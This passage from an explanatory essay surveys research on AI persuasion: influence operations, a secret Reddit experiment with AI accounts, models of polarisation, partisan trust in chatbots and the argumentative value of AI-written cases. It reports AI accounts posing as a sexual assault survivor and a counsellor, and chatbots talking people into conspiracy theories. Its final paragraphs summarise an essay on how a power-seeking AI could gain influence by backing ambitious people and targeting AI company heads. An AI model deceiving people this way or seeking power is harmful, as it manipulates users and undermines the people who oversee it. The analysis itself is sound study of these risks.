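Other operations have been less successful. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one called Stop News, whose main X account, Newstop Africa, had 172 followers and never got more than four reposts on a post. *Cheap Tricks*, a report by Graphika, a company that investigates online influence, concludes from engagement figures that AI-enabled operations still reach few real people.

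This evidence all comes from operations that someone caught. OpenAI can only see people who use its own models, and a swarm that passed for ordinary citizens would be the least likely to appear in these reports. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of influence, since Nadia can read 20 comments and revise her idea of the neighbourhood without clicking "like" on any of them. But the Iranian comments also had few views, so they can't have influenced many silent readers.

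### How much of the conversation AI writes

Detection software gives a broader picture because it doesn't depend on identifying the operator. Pangram, which sells such software, scanned more than a million posts that users of its browser extension came across between April and June 2026. On X, it classed 9% of posts of 50 to 250 words as fully AI-generated, and 29% of longer ones. The figures for Reddit were 3% and 13%, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* points out that this method counts posts people see, which is more useful than an estimate of everything on the internet. Cui (2026) reports in *Scrolling through ghosts* that GPTZero, a rival company, flagged over 18% of the social media posts it had scanned since mid-July.

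Those figures cover all subjects, and the share in political discussion could be quite different. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) looked for AI-generated text in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and found the least in communities devoted to discussion. In r/politics, the share peaked at 1.28% of comments in September 2023. The true share was probably higher, because the study counted only long comments that the detector flagged with at least 99% confidence. The data are also now two years old.

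*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) found rising use of AI in campaigns' own communications, but its estimates for X call for caution because the detector works best on texts of more than 100 words. Most comments in a fake crowd would be shorter than that, so the detector would be less reliable on them.

The share of text written by AI does not measure how many of the people behind it are fake. A detector may flag someone who asks ChatGPT to tidy up her sincere opinion, but it will not flag a paid human troll.

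### The secret experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users. This is the study that Linch cites. Users there award a mark called a delta to commenters who persuade them to reconsider an opinion. The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports how often comments earned a delta.

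| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Human users | 3% |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI that also had guesses about the author's age, politics and other traits | 18% |
| AI trained on the community's successful comments | 9% |

Personal information again made almost no difference. The version trained to fit the community's style did worse than the others, which counts slightly against the idea that blending in makes AI more convincing. But that version also used a different mix of models, and this community rewards good arguments more than most do.

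The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks because the researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI versions, while human users chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only the 478 that their authors or moderators did not later delete. Nobody checked whether the changes of mind lasted.

The experiment showed that AI accounts could pass as people for four months in a busy, moderated community. According to the researchers, no user suggested that AI might have written the comments. The experiment didn't test fabricated consensus, though, because the researchers used the accounts to try to win individual arguments rather than to create the appearance of a majority.

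The users had not agreed to take part. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found that the accounts had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The AI-written comments therefore claimed authority from experiences the AI had never had and groups it did not belong to. According to a statement quoted in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments*, the researchers wronged those groups as well as the users, damaged the community as a place for civil debate, and undermined trust in science.

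The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Its ethics committee had recommended changes, but the recommendations were not legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands against the researchers, who decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

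In the researchers' defence, one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content, they planned to tell the community afterwards, and people behave differently when they know someone is studying them. But the study could have been less secretive. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might see persuasive material, without saying what it would be about, and still ran a realistic eight-week test.

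### Whether a fake crowd changes minds

Before a fake crowd might change people's views, someone has to produce the comments, real people have to see them, and those people have to change their idea of what others think. AI has made the comments very cheap to produce. The evidence on whether real people see them is mostly discouraging for propagandists, and none of the studies above measured whether a crowd of AI accounts changed people's idea of what others think or their own views.

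Sceptics think the second stage will remain the obstacle. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor analysed 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections. Half were not deceptive, and people could easily have made the deceptive ones without AI, according to PulseAugur's *AI not driving political misinformation, study finds*. On this view, demand limits misinformation. People who want false stories about their opponents already have more than they can read, and other people ignore such stories, so extra supply changes little.

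That argument works well for fake videos and invented scandals, which people have to choose to watch or believe, but less well for fabricated consensus. Nadia came across the comments below a news story that interested her, without looking for propaganda. Her inference depended on the proportion of comments on each side, and a larger supply of fake comments changes that proportion directly. In a forum with 8 active members, 12 fake ones are a majority. La Cava and colleagues also found that AI-written comments on Reddit got about as much engagement as human ones, so AI text doesn't seem to be at a disadvantage once it is part of an existing conversation.

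An operator still has to get accounts into thousands of such conversations to affect a national election, which limits the danger, though affecting a local dispute takes far fewer.

Researchers could test the remaining stages without deceiving people who had not agreed to take part. They could recruit participants to use a mock forum, tell them that some of the content might be artificial, and randomly vary how many apparent members of their own party support a policy. They would first ask participants what share of the party supports the policy, then ask for their own view, and repeat both questions a month later. If only the first answer changed, the forum would have given participants a false picture of public opinion without changing their own views.

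A fake crowd could do damage even when people recognise it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure, because users who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting the real ones. Genuine citizens would then be accused of being bots, and attention might shift towards celebrities and politicians whose identity nobody doubts. But they also say that people may rely more on accountable news outlets, and that platforms that make money from engagement have a reason to step in before their users leave.

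## How persuasive AI and political polarisation affect each other

People can use chatbots, websites or fake crowds to win over the public or to divide it. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) argues that a government may prefer to keep the public evenly divided rather than win over as many people as possible, and that cheaper persuasion would let it reach that division sooner. Polarisation also affects how people respond to AI, because people in a divided country judge an AI system partly by which side it seems to be on.

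### Why a government might want a divided public

Kunievsky's argument is a mathematical model and uses no data on real governments. In the model, an elite, meaning whoever holds power, repeatedly chooses between two policies, and its preference can change with circumstances. It needs majority support to act, but it can first spend resources to shift public opinion. The elite may be selfish or public-spirited, since the model assumes only that it prefers one of the policies.

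Suppose Nadia's council decides every year whether to have a congestion charge. In some years its leaders want the charge for the revenue, and in others they want to drop it because shops are struggling. Let p be the share of residents who support the charge. The leaders can have the charge if p is above ½, drop it if p is below ½, and choose either if p is exactly ½. Getting the policy they want is worth H to them.

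Moving support from p to p′ costs more the further it has to move, and each extra point costs more than the last. Kunievsky's simulations use the formula:

c = k(p′ − p)²

k is high when persuasion is expensive. To reverse a majority, the leaders only need to bring its share down to 50%. The table uses invented numbers to show what this costs when getting their way is worth H = 1 to the leaders.

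| Support for the charge | Cost of reversing it, k = 10 | Cost of reversing it, k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 0.625 |

Reversing a 90% majority costs 400 times as much as reversing a 52% majority and, when k is 10, more than it is worth. Kunievsky uses Δ for the largest shift in opinion worth making, which is the one whose cost equals H. In this example Δ = √(H/k) ≈ 0.32, so the leaders would leave any majority above about 82% alone.

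A narrow majority therefore works as insurance in case leaders change their minds. Suppose 60% of residents support the charge and the leaders want it this year, but have a 50% chance of wanting to drop it next year. If they do nothing now, they face a 50% chance of a cost of 0.1 next year, or an expected cost of 0.05. Lowering support to 56.7% now would cost 0.011 and reduce next year's expected cost to 0.022. The total would be 0.033, so the leaders do better by campaigning slightly against their own policy.

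Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion further from an even split:

|p′ − ½| ≤ |p − ½|

The elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards the middle. If persuasion becomes cheaper, each move is at least as large as before.

### When rivals take turns in power

An even split is less attractive to a party that expects to lose power, because its rival can also easily reverse a narrow majority. Kunievsky's second model has two parties that alternate in office and always want opposite policies. The party in office may prefer a majority just large enough that its rival won't find it worth reversing. These "semi-lock" positions are at ½ + Δ and ½ − Δ, or about 82% and 18% when k is 10.

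Suppose the party in office wants the charge this year, with a 50% chance of wanting it again next year, and 70% of residents support it. If the party does nothing, it gets 1 this year and nothing next year, because reversing a 70% majority is worthwhile for the rival. Raising support to 82% lowers the party's payoff by about 0.14 but protects the charge from the rival, which is worth an expected 0.5 next year, so the party is better off building a consensus. If support starts at 52%, raising it to 82% lowers the payoff by 0.88, which is more than the party gains, so it leaves the public divided.

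Cheaper persuasion makes a consensus harder to protect. If k halves to 5, the party needs a majority of about 95% to deter its rival. Below k = 4, the rival could afford to reverse even unanimous support. Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry show the same pattern. A stable consensus can survive when persuasion is expensive. When it is cheap, neither party can stop the other from winning the public back, so both push opinion towards an even split.

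### The assumptions behind the result

The weakest assumption is that people keep the opinions the elite persuades them to adopt, since most of a chatbot's effect fades within months. If most residents return to their old views within a year, the council will have lost most of its protection before it needs it.

The leaders have a reason to weaken their own majority in advance only because each extra point costs more than the last. If every point cost the same, they would be paying for certain now to avoid a 50% chance of paying the same amount later. They would still stop at 50% whenever they reversed a hostile majority, so some of the tendency towards division would remain.

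They stop at exactly 50% because in the model they can measure opinion perfectly and they win every tie. A real government has to allow for polling errors and turnout, so it would probably want a margin. The target also depends on the threshold the rules set. If the charge needed two-thirds support, the most convenient level of support would be near two-thirds rather than half.

Even if all the assumptions held, the result would only concern division over a policy. Kunievsky measures polarisation by how far the public is from unanimity, and acknowledges that this differs from affective polarisation, which is about hostility. The model also leaves out the harms of division, such as political violence, that might lead a public-spirited government to avoid dividing the public.

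Finally, both parties in the model can persuade everyone at the same cost. That is unlikely if people trust their own side's AI systems and distrust the other side's.

### Whether the camps use different assistants

So far, Democrats and Republicans mostly use the same assistants. In February 2026, 44% of US adults said they used ChatGPT and 24% used Gemini, compared with 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). In a consumer survey described in EMI's *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT.

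Republicans and Democrats are diverging faster in their trust in AI than in their use of it. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026. In October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) also found that Republicans viewed AI more favourably than Americans overall. This is surprising, since most tests find that assistants lean left. People may be judging the industry and its relationship with the government more than the answers they get. The gap also largely disappears when the question is about voting. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

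An assistant's reputation can be a poor guide to how it answers. Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, but Americans who judged how the main models of late summer 2025 answered contentious political questions rated Grok the most left-wing, according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. A year later, a different test gave almost the opposite result. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that when researchers asked newer models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races, Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's model chose the Democrat in 97%.

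The models often chose the candidate who was unlikely to win the district. OpenAI's model chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface and that the results didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

An assistant's political answers can also vary with what it remembers about the user. In the last days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked it the same election questions with its memory of their past conversations switched on and off. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 SD, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The difference was mostly in what ChatGPT emphasised, and it recommended a candidate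 outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These preliminary results don't show whether such a small slant changes anyone's opinion.

### Grok as a referee

On X, users can tag Grok during an argument, and everyone in the thread can read its reply. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of more than a million posts, describes people using Grok as an authoritative arbiter in polarised debates.

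Refereeing seems to be only a minority of what Grok does, though. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. Politics was the most common topic, at 38%, but users asked Grok to take part in a debate, for example by saying who was right, in only 12.5% of requests. They asked it to verify something in 17.8% and simply wanted information in 36.6%. Most users (76.8%) appeared only once in the sample. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, so Grok usually informed few people besides the person who asked.

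X also has Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write corrections to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if contributors who usually rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. For the posts that Bobek and colleagues studied, the first such note typically took 21 hours, while Grok answered within three minutes of a request. Grok is faster partly because contributors don't have to agree on its answers before they appear. *Fact-check?* (2026) counted about thirty Grok answers for every queried post with a displayed note. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link.

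The choice of AI fact-checker also differs by party. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examined 1.67 million fact-checking requests to two AI assistants on X, Grok and Perplexity. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. When both assistants rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated it true and the other false. A user who disliked one verdict could therefore sometimes get the opposite one from the other assistant.

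Both assistants were still useful. In a sample of 100 posts, one agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and the other 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that the assistants' fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, about as much as professional ones do. But Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, which didn't happen with Perplexity.

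Asking an AI to correct misinformation might still make arguments less hostile. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people made themselves with 50 that they made by calling on Grok. Personal attacks followed 72% of the corrections people made themselves and none of those made with Grok. The people who called on Grok may have differed in other ways from those who didn't, so this small study can't show that Grok prevented the attacks.

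### What accusations of bias do to persuasion

Politicians have begun to accuse AI systems of being biased towards the other side. Donald Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while prominent Democrats have warned that it reproduces human prejudices. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how much such accusations weaken a chatbot's influence.

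The 2,144 American participants each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits shrink national wealth. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources from the opposing party. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Trump (for Democrats) or Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans). The control group saw a blank screen.

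Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group, but by only 0.86 after the stronger warning. The stronger warning reduced the change by 28%, and the milder one by 23%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

These percentages could understate the effect of the warnings. The researchers had selected people who agreed with a mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have given a lower rating the second time even without a conversation. If so, persuasion accounts for less than 1.20 points, and the 0.34 points lost with the warnings are a larger share of the persuasive effect. Still, ChatGPT was quite persuasive to people who had just seen OpenAI's CEO pictured with a political opponent.

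People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but they weren't noticeably more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which people look for ways to defend their own side. It could also be ordinary caution, since it is sensible to argue harder with a source you have been told is biased. The warning had no clearly different effect on strong partisans or on people who especially disliked the other party, which fits ordinary caution slightly better. Having the chatbot argue for true claims with some people and false claims with others would help to settle this, because cautious people should resist the false claims more.

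The experiment shows how partisan distrust can block correction, because ChatGPT was arguing for the view that most experts hold. The same distrust would also protect people from a chatbot's false claims. Suppose Nadia believes that a chatbot sides with her political opponents, and it gives her an accurate traffic count and an invented asthma figure. Unless she can tell which is accurate, she will resist both, and so miss a true belief while avoiding a false one.

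If she distrusts only the other camp's assistants, she also remains open to false claims from one her own camp trusts, which is where she most needs protection. Her party has a reason to encourage this distrust whether or not the accusation is fair. In Kunievsky's terms, it raises a rival's cost of persuading the party's supporters. The stronger warning also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (by 0.20 SD), so an accusation could keep supporters from hearing the other side at all.

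### Conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a chatbot could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Distrust would seem to protect these beliefs especially well, since many conspiracy theories include an explanation of why outsiders lie. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. The chatbot received these reasons and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the person that the theory was false. They then talked for three rounds, or about eight minutes.

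The Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average among 2,190 participants, and that the change lasted at least two months. A fact-check of a sample of the chatbot's claims found that 99% were true. A person who started at 80 out of 100 would typically have ended at about 64, still more convinced than not. The effect also appeared among people who considered the theory very important to their identity, according to Costello and colleagues, quoted in Such Science's *short dialogues with AI chatbots can reduce people’s belief in conspiracy theories*.

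*Just the Facts* (2026), which removed features of these conversations one at a time to see which were necessary, reports that the standard deviation of participants' belief ratings rose from 15.6 before the standard conversation to 24.6 after it. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because participants had to start in the upper half of the scale but could finish anywhere on it. The increase also suggests a difference between people that an average doesn't show: some gave up much of their belief while others barely moved.

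These results don't contradict those of DiGiuseppe and Robison, whose warning weakened persuasion without stopping it. The two sets of experiments also tested different kinds of distrust. In a later experiment described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, belief fell by about 12 points whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to an "expert". Participants in these conspiracy experiments weren't told that the chatbot worked for their opponents. People seem to care more about whose side their conversation partner is on than about whether it is a machine.

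A chatbot that corrects a false belief about a group may also improve feelings towards that group. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory either talked with a version of Claude that argued against it or joined one of two control groups. Talking with Claude reduced belief in the theories and improved attitudes towards Jews among those who had started out unfavourable.

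*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that the same method can spread conspiracy theories. Whether these conversations correct or mislead people therefore depends on the chatbot operator's instructions and safeguards.

### Conversations with a simulated opponent

Persuading people about an issue doesn't necessarily make them like their political opponents more. Two recent sets of experiments measured affective polarisation by asking people how warmly they felt towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100.

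Many people avoid talking to political opponents, so Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, began by testing whether an AI would make it easier. Participants chose between a three-minute conversation about immigration with an opponent and time spent thinking about their own death. On average, they would accept 9.65 minutes of thinking about death to avoid a human opponent, but only 5.06 minutes to avoid an AI opponent.

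In the next experiments, people talked with a chatbot that answered as a typical member of the other party. Democrats who spent ten minutes asking a simulated Republican about environmental policy then rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 on average. The average was 17 both for Democrats who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot and for those who had played Space Invaders. In another experiment, 67% of people who had just talked with a simulated opponent chose talking with a real one over thinking about death, compared with 61% of the control group.

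The conversations seem to have worked mainly by correcting false ideas about opponents. Democrats thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, when the average Republican moderately supported them. The simulated Republican was also less supportive of these products than real Republicans, but it was closer to the truth than the Democrats' guesses, so talking to it still made their beliefs more accurate.

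In an experiment with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation raised warmth towards Republicans by 9.75 points, but only about 1 point remained a week later, too little to distinguish from zero. When Lira Luttges and colleagues combined this follow-up with another, they found a small lasting effect of 0.12 SD, mostly among the more extreme partisans. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would add up to a larger lasting effect.

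### Opinions, hostility and identity

Hostility can fall without any change of opinion. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. Affective polarisation, measured as the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other, averaged 47.5 points at the start.

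| Chatbot's role | Effect on the warmth gap, compared with an ally who agreed |
|---|---|
| Opponent who agreed | −5.3 points |
| Ally who disagreed | −3.1 points |
| Opponent who disagreed | −3.0 points, less reliable |

None of the conversations detectably changed people's own positions on the issue. But people who talked with an opponent who agreed with them came to think the other party was about 11 points closer to their own position. After a month, the differences in hostility had disappeared.

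Every participant had some political conversation, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from conversations with like-minded allies making people more hostile. This matters because a sycophantic assistant resembles an ally who always agrees.

People could also change their opinions without becoming less hostile. Chatbots have changed opinions about policies and candidates in many experiments, but most of those experiments didn't measure how people felt about the other party. A campaign could therefore persuade Nadia to support the charge without reducing her dislike of the party that proposed it.

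There is less evidence about political identity. A preference for one candidate is a poor measure of it, since Nadia could vote against her party once and still feel that she belongs to it. The closest test is the disagreeing ally in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. That conversation narrowed the warmth gap mainly by making people feel 2.3 points cooler towards their own party, which isn't obviously an improvement. It also produced the experiment's only effect still detectable a month later, when people still saw their party as about 4 points further from their own position on the issue. The experiment didn't measure whether their sense of belonging had changed, so they may have felt no less loyal.

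## When a convincing argument stops being evidence

Researchers have used much the same kind of chatbot conversation to argue people both out of and into conspiracy theories. Wei Dai imagined a more general version long before those experiments. A user enters "any conclusion that you want to argue (including moral conclusions)" and describes the audience, and an AI system returns the most convincing case for that conclusion. He thought nobody could then join a discussion, online or offline, without risking their own values. AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quotes the scenario in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, an essay he wrote when GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was new.

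Nadia normally takes a convincing argument as a sign that its conclusion is probably true. But if a persuasive AI system convinces her that the congestion charge will clear her street, and could just as easily have convinced her that the charge will fill it with cars, then her being convinced is not evidence of how the charge will affect traffic.

### Deller's argument, premise by premise

Ari Deller, a philosopher at Cambridge, developed this worry into a full argument in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026). It has five steps:

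1. Within our lifetimes, AI systems will become far more persuasive than people.
2. They will not become reliably truthful to the same degree.
3. They will therefore produce convincing arguments for any conclusion, including false ones.
4. These bad arguments will make up a large share of the convincing arguments people come across.
5. Finding an argument convincing will then be little reason to think it is a good one. Beliefs that people form this way won't be knowledge, even when they are true.

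The gap between persuasiveness and truthfulness can arise without bad intentions. People can tell when something has persuaded them, so a company can train a model to persuade them more often. It can't train for truth in the same way when the people grading the answers don't know what is true. Deller expects this to become more common as AI's arguments go beyond human expertise.

Chatbots in the 2025 experiments tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found that models could win over debaters and audiences without being able to show that they understood the quality of an argument. But persuasive AI isn't always less accurate, since some of the AI persuaders in 2026 were more accurate than the humans they beat.

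The last step introduces what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, a reason that removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Deller's example is a heat test for diamonds, which conduct heat unusually well. Jewellers could rely on the test until the 1990s, when manufacturers began mass-producing moissanite, a different stone that also passes it. A jeweller who relied on the test after that might still be holding a real diamond, but wouldn't know that it was real.

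Deller's argument depends on how many of the convincing arguments in circulation are bad. A single moissanite wouldn't have ruined the test, and Deller isn't making the old sceptical argument that we can't trust anything that might mislead us. *Defeater Goes External*, a paper on when beliefs lose their justification, likewise holds that a defeater needs reliable evidence of its own, not just a suspicion of error. By that standard, Nadia can't dismiss a case for the charge just because an AI might have written it. She would need evidence that many of the convincing arguments she meets are bad, and nobody has measured how many are.

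### How much a convincing argument should move someone

Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 20% chance that the charge will reduce traffic on her street. She also knows that true claims of this kind get a convincing argument 90% of the time and false ones 30% of the time. If she hears a convincing argument, the chance that the claim is true becomes:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

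Now suppose AI makes it easier to argue for anything, and the two rates rise to 95% and 90%. The same calculation gives 0.19 / 0.91, or about 21%. True claims get convincing arguments more often than before, but such an argument now raises the probability that a claim is true by only about one percentage point.

| Rate for true claims | Rate for false claims | Nadia's belief after one convincing argument |
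|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 21% |
| 100% | 90% | 22% |
| 95% | 10% | 70% |

The last two rows suggest that a remedy would have to make AI worse at defending false claims, which helps a great deal. Making it even better at defending true claims barely helps.

Hearing more arguments doesn't solve the problem either. At the original rates, two independent convincing arguments would raise Nadia's confidence from 20% to 69%. At rates of 95% and 90%, she would need 26 to pass 50%, and they wouldn't be independent if the same system had written them all.

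Failing to find a convincing argument would become more informative than finding one. If an AI could argue convincingly for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, a failure would halve the odds that the claim is true and lower Nadia's belief to 11%. She could therefore ask an AI for the best case on each side and learn something if one was weak, provided the company hadn't stopped its model from arguing that side properly.

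These calculations assume that Nadia's only evidence is how convincing she finds the argument. If she can look up the traffic count or follow each step of a proof, she gains evidence that doesn't depend on the persuader's skill. The loss would be worst for claims that people can't check, such as forecasts, statistics from sources they can't see, and moral principles.

### What people lose by not listening

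If convincing arguments are such weak evidence, it is reasonable to ignore them. Reading them takes time, and people don't adjust their beliefs as precisely as the formula requires. The AI persuaders of 2026 moved opinions by about 13 points on average. If the evidence justified a move of one point, Nadia would end up closer to the right level of confidence by not reading the argument.

But she would then also ignore the engineer whose traffic count is sound. Similarly, a chatbot could correct people who believed conspiracy theories only if they listened to it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* attributes these corrections to the facts and evidence the chatbot supplies. A public that had stopped responding to facts and evidence would lose that benefit.

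When people can't judge an argument, they can judge the speaker instead. Kokotajlo quotes another writer, Benquo, who asked, "What if most people already live in that world?" Benquo suggested that such people would ignore sophisticated arguments and look for signs, preferably hard to fake, that the speaker belongs to their group. Kokotajlo thinks people have lived in such a world to some extent for millennia.

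The experiments only partly support this. Many people changed their minds when given facts by a machine that didn't obviously belong to any group, so they hadn't stopped listening to arguments. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warning people that ChatGPT favoured the other party reduced its persuasive effect by about a quarter.

Reputation can be a good guide, because a neighbour who misled Nadia would have to face her afterwards. But it is less fair to newcomers and people from unpopular groups, who would struggle to be heard even when they were right. Loyalty is a worse guide than reputation on factual questions.

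Deller adds that persuasive AI could intensify motivated reasoning. If Nadia wanted to keep opposing the charge, she could ask an AI for a convincing case against it. This temptation would be hard to resist because she would now have respectable reasons for the belief she found attractive.

### Too many arguments, or too few owners

The philosopher Robin McKenna agrees that convincing arguments could lose their value as evidence, but thinks this could happen without any great advance in AI. *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (McKenna, 2026) points out that moissanite made the diamond test unreliable just by passing it and being plentiful. AI arguments are already at least as persuasive as good human ones and cost almost nothing to produce, so people on every side of a dispute can generate them in huge numbers. Many of these arguments must be bad, since their conclusions contradict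 each other, and nobody has time to examine more than a few.

McKenna also considers the awkward comparison with human intellectuals, who have always argued persuasively for incompatible conclusions. Few people think this makes it impossible to learn anything from them. McKenna's explanation is that good arguments take people a lot of work, which limits the supply, and AI removes that limit.

The 2026 experiments fit this account better than Deller's forecast, since AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come from quantity. But that was quantity within one conversation, and McKenna is worried about the total supply. Editors, search engines and friends determine which arguments from that supply people see. Nadia might read three articles about the charge in a month, and ten thousand others would affect her only if they reached her this way.

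McKenna's earlier *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025) gives more weight to who controls the supply of arguments. It compares chatbots to the Sophists of ancient Greece, who taught rhetoric for money and are remembered, perhaps unfairly, for arguing any side. McKenna doesn't think it is irrational to change your mind because a chatbot gave you good reasons. A well-informed and trustworthy friend would be better, but such friends are rare. He worries mainly that a few companies could dominate what he calls the marketplace of arguments, the stock of arguments people use to discuss public issues. Ideally, this stock would include the main arguments on every side in reasonable proportion. A company that could produce almost unlimited arguments could change the proportions, even with good intentions.

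It could also do so by refusing to argue for some positions. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this would give power to AI's suppliers even if all its users had equal access. Government control isn't obviously safer. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) expects a free market in persuasive AI to make advertising and marketing far more effective, but warns that authoritarian regimes could use a government monopoly to stay in power.

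McKenna's argument about domination depends on only a few organisations being able to build such systems. That premise looks weaker now that researchers have made a small open-source model as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Cheap open models would weaken the large companies' control, but they would worsen McKenna's other problem, the flood of arguments.

### How far persuasion could go

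Deller's conclusion requires only that false claims get convincing arguments almost as often as true ones, not that an AI could talk anyone into anything. How close the two rates could come depends partly on how persuadable people are.

McKenna suspects there is a limit. He draws on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people are epistemically vigilant, meaning they watch for signs that a speaker is unreliable or doesn't have their interests at heart. McKenna thinks this helps explain why propaganda and advertising usually achieve so little. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes has similarly argued that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate.

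Deller replies that vigilance doesn't restore arguments' value as evidence. If people accept AI's arguments, the problem remains, and if they reject everything suspicious, they lose good arguments too. This reply omits the most hopeful possibility, that people reject bad arguments more often than good ones. Even a moderate ability to do that would keep a gap between the rates at which good and bad arguments convince people. But participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell which persuaders were making inaccurate claims. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* found that people became more critical when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved, though general suspicion would lower both rates.

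Different audiences also need different arguments. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia use a mathematical model in which two reasonable people see the same evidence and move further apart because they have different background assumptions about what it means. If Nadia trusts the council's traffic counts and her neighbour thinks the council invents them, a new count could convince her and confirm his suspicions. To persuade him, someone would first have to change his view of the council. The model's predictions fitted a sample of 3,051 debates from r/ChangeMyView.

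This rules out a single argument that works on everyone, but Wei Dai's imagined system also receives a description of its audience. It could write one argument for Nadia and another for her neighbour. So far, such tailoring has added less than half a point to a chatbot's effect.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI seeking power wouldn't need to convince everyone. It could help several ambitious people, then focus on those who made progress. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained enormous power without superhuman abilities. If they were partly lucky, an AI could wait for a crisis and back enough candidates for one to get lucky too. The essay also cites "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions during long involvement with a chatbot, as evidence that some people are already easy to influence. The heads of AI companies would be obvious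 early targets because their products reach so many people.

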